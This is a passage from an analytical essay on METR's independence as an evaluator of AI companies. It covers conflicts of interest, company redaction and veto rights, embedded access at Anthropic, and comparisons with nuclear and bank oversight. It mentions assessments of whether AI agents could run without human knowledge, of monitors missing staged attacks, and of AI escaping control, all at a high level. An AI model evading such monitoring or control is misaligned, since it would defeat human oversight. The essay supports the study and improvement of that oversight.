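The test is narrower and covers only the conflicts of the staff who worked on a particular assessment and what they contributed. Bak-Coleman names no METR assessment and no conflicted person who worked on one, so he hasn't shown that METR broke its policy. He does show that METR could follow the policy and still fail to persuade the public. If everyone on an assessment has a minor tie to the same circle of companies and funders, METR might find each tie immaterial, but an outsider might still think the team belonged to the industry.

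Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing safety and benchmarking groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. The alternatives in her article have problems too. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models, which would give the job to direct competitors. The White House prefers that the industry police itself, which would not address evaluators' closeness to the industry.

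### Disclosure, recusal and wider hiring

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, and they are good reasons for METR to employ some former company staff, but not for letting someone assess her husband's organisation or the company she worked for last year. With around 35 employees, METR has few people to cover for anyone it recuses, but it assesses several companies, so a researcher who is too close to OpenAI can usually assess Google instead.

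METR's other defence, that it discloses its ties and lets readers judge, works best for ties that are specific and fairly weak. A reader who learns that an assessment's lead author left OpenAI four years ago and owns no shares can decide how much to discount it, probably very little. The statement that "some METR staff" have friends at AI companies is less useful, because readers can't tell whether those people worked on the assessment or which company their friends work for. A more exact statement would intrude on people's private lives, so METR would do better to keep staff with close friends on a company's safety team off assessments of that company.

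Bak-Coleman drew his map of the network largely from what organisations publish about themselves, so disclosure does almost nothing to answer his objection. METR could answer it only by bringing in different people. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit among its recent hires. New PhDs are less likely to own AI company shares or to have a former boss at Anthropic, but many of their classmates will have gone to AI companies, and they may want to follow. METR could also recruit from outside AI, for example accident investigators, statisticians and bank examiners, who know how to question a powerful institution and have careers to return to in their own fields. They would need help with the technical details, which former AI company staff could provide without leading the assessment.

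## Editorial independence: who controls METR's access and what it may publish

METR had little editorial independence when it began testing companies' models. In its first pilot, while it was still ARC Evals, it examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and it published an account of the work in March 2023. METR later wrote that it had done its early work under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation, and it asked people not to call the pilots audits. It worried about giving false reassurance, because some people had come to believe that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming, which it could not promise.

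METR accepts restrictive terms because it can do little without the companies' permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models, going back to the 2023 pilot, and METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can't test a model that exists only inside a company unless the company gives it access, and much of its recent work concerns such models.

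### The Frontier Risk Report

By early 2026 METR had negotiated better terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It described this as notice rather than a request for approval, though it made small corrections and additions after they responded.

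None of the four companies could veto the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. But any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. This weakens the report, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found and left. Even if no company left, the option to leave may have influenced the report, because METR had a reason to keep all four companies comfortable until they had signed off.

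The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that several interesting details were removed without mention.

METR acknowledges that it agreed to these terms because its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It says this affected both the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. For example, it offered the silent exit, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

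Cutting a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing, as long as METR is equally strict with weak claims that make a company look good. Readers lose more when METR avoids comparing companies. A customer or a legislator would want to know which of the four companies is the most careless, and fear of coming last might do more to improve a company's safeguards than a general finding about the industry.

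One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in the spring, but it is a little less true now that AI companies have promised the White House they will work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can still keep that promise without METR. Anthropic, for example, is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

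### New terms in October 2026

METR's terms improved unevenly. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release and drafted a summary of the results. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text, which Anthropic published in its own document about the model.

Seven weeks later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. According to the review, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. An unused veto is still a problem, because reviewers who know that the company can suppress their review may write a milder one. There is no sign that this happened here, but a reader would be unlikely to notice if it had.

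METR agreed to that review before it published its current principles for working with AI companies on 14 October 2026. Under these principles, METR may tell readers whether a company has used its redaction right and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. METR did much the same in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but this is now a standing condition of its work with companies.

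| METR's work | Could the company block publication? | What could the company change? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | It could remove non-public information about itself |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Not stated | It could edit the text, subject to METR's final approval |
| Misalignment review (20 October 2026) | Yes | It could redact any part |
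| AI research assessment (5 November 2026) | No, under the October terms | It could redact any non-public information |

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun embedding METR's evaluators. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people at the evaluator METR employee-like internal access, with no veto over publishing risk analysis").

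Anthropic therefore can't stop METR from publishing, but it can decide how much of the evidence METR includes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's redaction right as covering certain sensitive findings. METR describes it more broadly in the reports it published in November, as covering any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, because the main reason to embed evaluators is to let them see such information.

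Suppose that Corvid gives the hypothetical evaluator Plumbline inside access, and Plumbline finds that Corvid's monitoring missed 40 of 100 staged attacks. Under such a right, Plumbline may publish its conclusion that the monitoring is inadequate. Corvid may remove both numbers and the description of the attacks, and Plumbline may then add that its conclusion depends on evidence Corvid removed. Readers learn that Plumbline has reasons for concern, but they can't tell whether the monitoring missed 40 per cent of the attacks or 5 per cent, so they can't judge whether "inadequate" is fair.

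### What Anthropic removed in November

METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, two months before the announcement, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps to build its successors, each generation may arrive sooner, leaving outsiders less time to notice a problem with one model before the next is in use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

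METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

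Readers can check part of the argument. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also shows that this estimate is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. An outsider could roughly repeat the calculation using the public scores of released models, and could challenge METR's method.

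The step from that range to "about twice" is much harder to check, as is the 80 per cent, because METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR's team was not unanimous. Readers most need to see the evidence in a case like this, where competent people could disagree about it. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

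METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it depends on opaque judgment. Financial auditors can keep most of their working papers private partly because the rules they apply are publicly known. AI evaluators have no comparable rules yet, so their private judgments are worth less.

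Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because publishing a method for faster AI research could have sped up the race that METR is worried about. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post reported by the Associated Press that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. A company that simply wanted to keep its secrets would give the same reason, and METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it.

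Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not use its right just to avoid embarrassment. In August it had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic let METR publish all of this.

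A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), goes further. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding was unfavorable to Anthropic, which had just told the public otherwise, and it was published under the same redaction right.

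The redactions would be easier to accept if someone other than Anthropic had a say in them. METR could state which ones it considered unnecessary. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could read the full text and report whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic could also agree to release the missing passages after a year or two, when they would be of little use to a competitor. Even without these changes, the assessment gave the public more information than it had before. The Associated Press, in a story the Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), considered the findings significant because AI companies had supplied most of what people know about the technology and its risks.

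### Too few people?

Gyges also objects that METR is too small and lacks the authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment studied one question at one company and took about 27 weeks of one person's time. METR's side does not dispute the general point. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

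METR can usefully examine the arguments Anthropic makes for its own safety, even though it can't watch everything that happens inside the company, because a few people can find the flaws in an argument. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

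Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the possible danger of AI greatly speeding up research well before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

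METR accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR wrote a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it also published the original and recommended reading that one, so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic made any changes. Few companies would want this published, which makes it some of the best evidence that METR decides for itself what to say.

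METR criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and in its February and August 2026 reports, but each time accepted that the risk was low. A sceptic could say that METR always ends up agreeing. This may just be because the risk was low, as METR's tests suggested that the models could not yet do the most dangerous things. But METR has yet to face the hardest case, in which it believes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company that controls its access disagrees.

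### Access without legal powers

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic allows it to. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR has no legal power to demand documents or to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave, and it can't stop a model's release.

A company can also promise more access than it delivers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that OpenAI would embed evaluators with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. If he is right, METR can only accept the access OpenAI offers or refuse to take part.

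Other dangerous industries have had outsiders working on site for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. A plant employs hundreds of people, so METR's six people at Anthropic are not unreasonably few by headcount alone. But federal rules require the plant's operator to give the inspectors the same access as its regular employees, and the inspectors can call on a large agency with detailed written standards. The Commission can also order a reactor to shut down. It moves inspectors to new sites after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect, and METR could do the same.

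The Commission gets most of its money from fees paid by the companies it regulates. METR's funding rules would forbid this, but it does little harm to the Commission's independence, because the law sets the fees and a plant can't choose a more lenient inspector. METR, by contrast, takes no money from the companies it evaluates but needs their permission to do the work.

Bank supervision is a better comparison for the redactions. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks and can see practically any record they ask for, yet the public sees even less of their findings than it saw of METR's in November. A bank may not reveal its own confidential rating. People tolerate the secrecy because the supervisor can act on what it finds, such as by ordering the bank to change its practices. METR has no such power, and its influence comes almost entirely from what it publishes, so a redaction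 weakens METR more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter has no legal force, but its minimum conditions for embedding include full editorial control for the evaluator. METR's conclusions meet this condition, because METR wrote and published them without needing anyone's approval. METR's control over the evidence is more doubtful. Under AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, a developer may not remove unfavourable findings. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information could on paper let it do so, because an unfavourable finding can itself be non-public. METR's agreements would be safer if they explicitly barred companies from redacting conclusions about risk and limited redactions to a few defined kinds of secret.

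*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, goes further and recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessments should cover how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. METR has made a start, since the *Frontier Risk Report* includes some findings from an embedded exercise to find weaknesses at Anthropic. But METR's November assessment was about the speed of research, and its October review of misalignment relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report.

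The paper also calls for a clear escalation procedure. Apollo Research, another evaluator that OpenAI has agreed to let in, gives a reason for one in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. If METR's team at Anthropic saw something alarming and the managers responsible dismissed it, an agreed procedure could entitle the team to go to Anthropic's board within days, and then to a government agency, without first negotiating what it was allowed to say.
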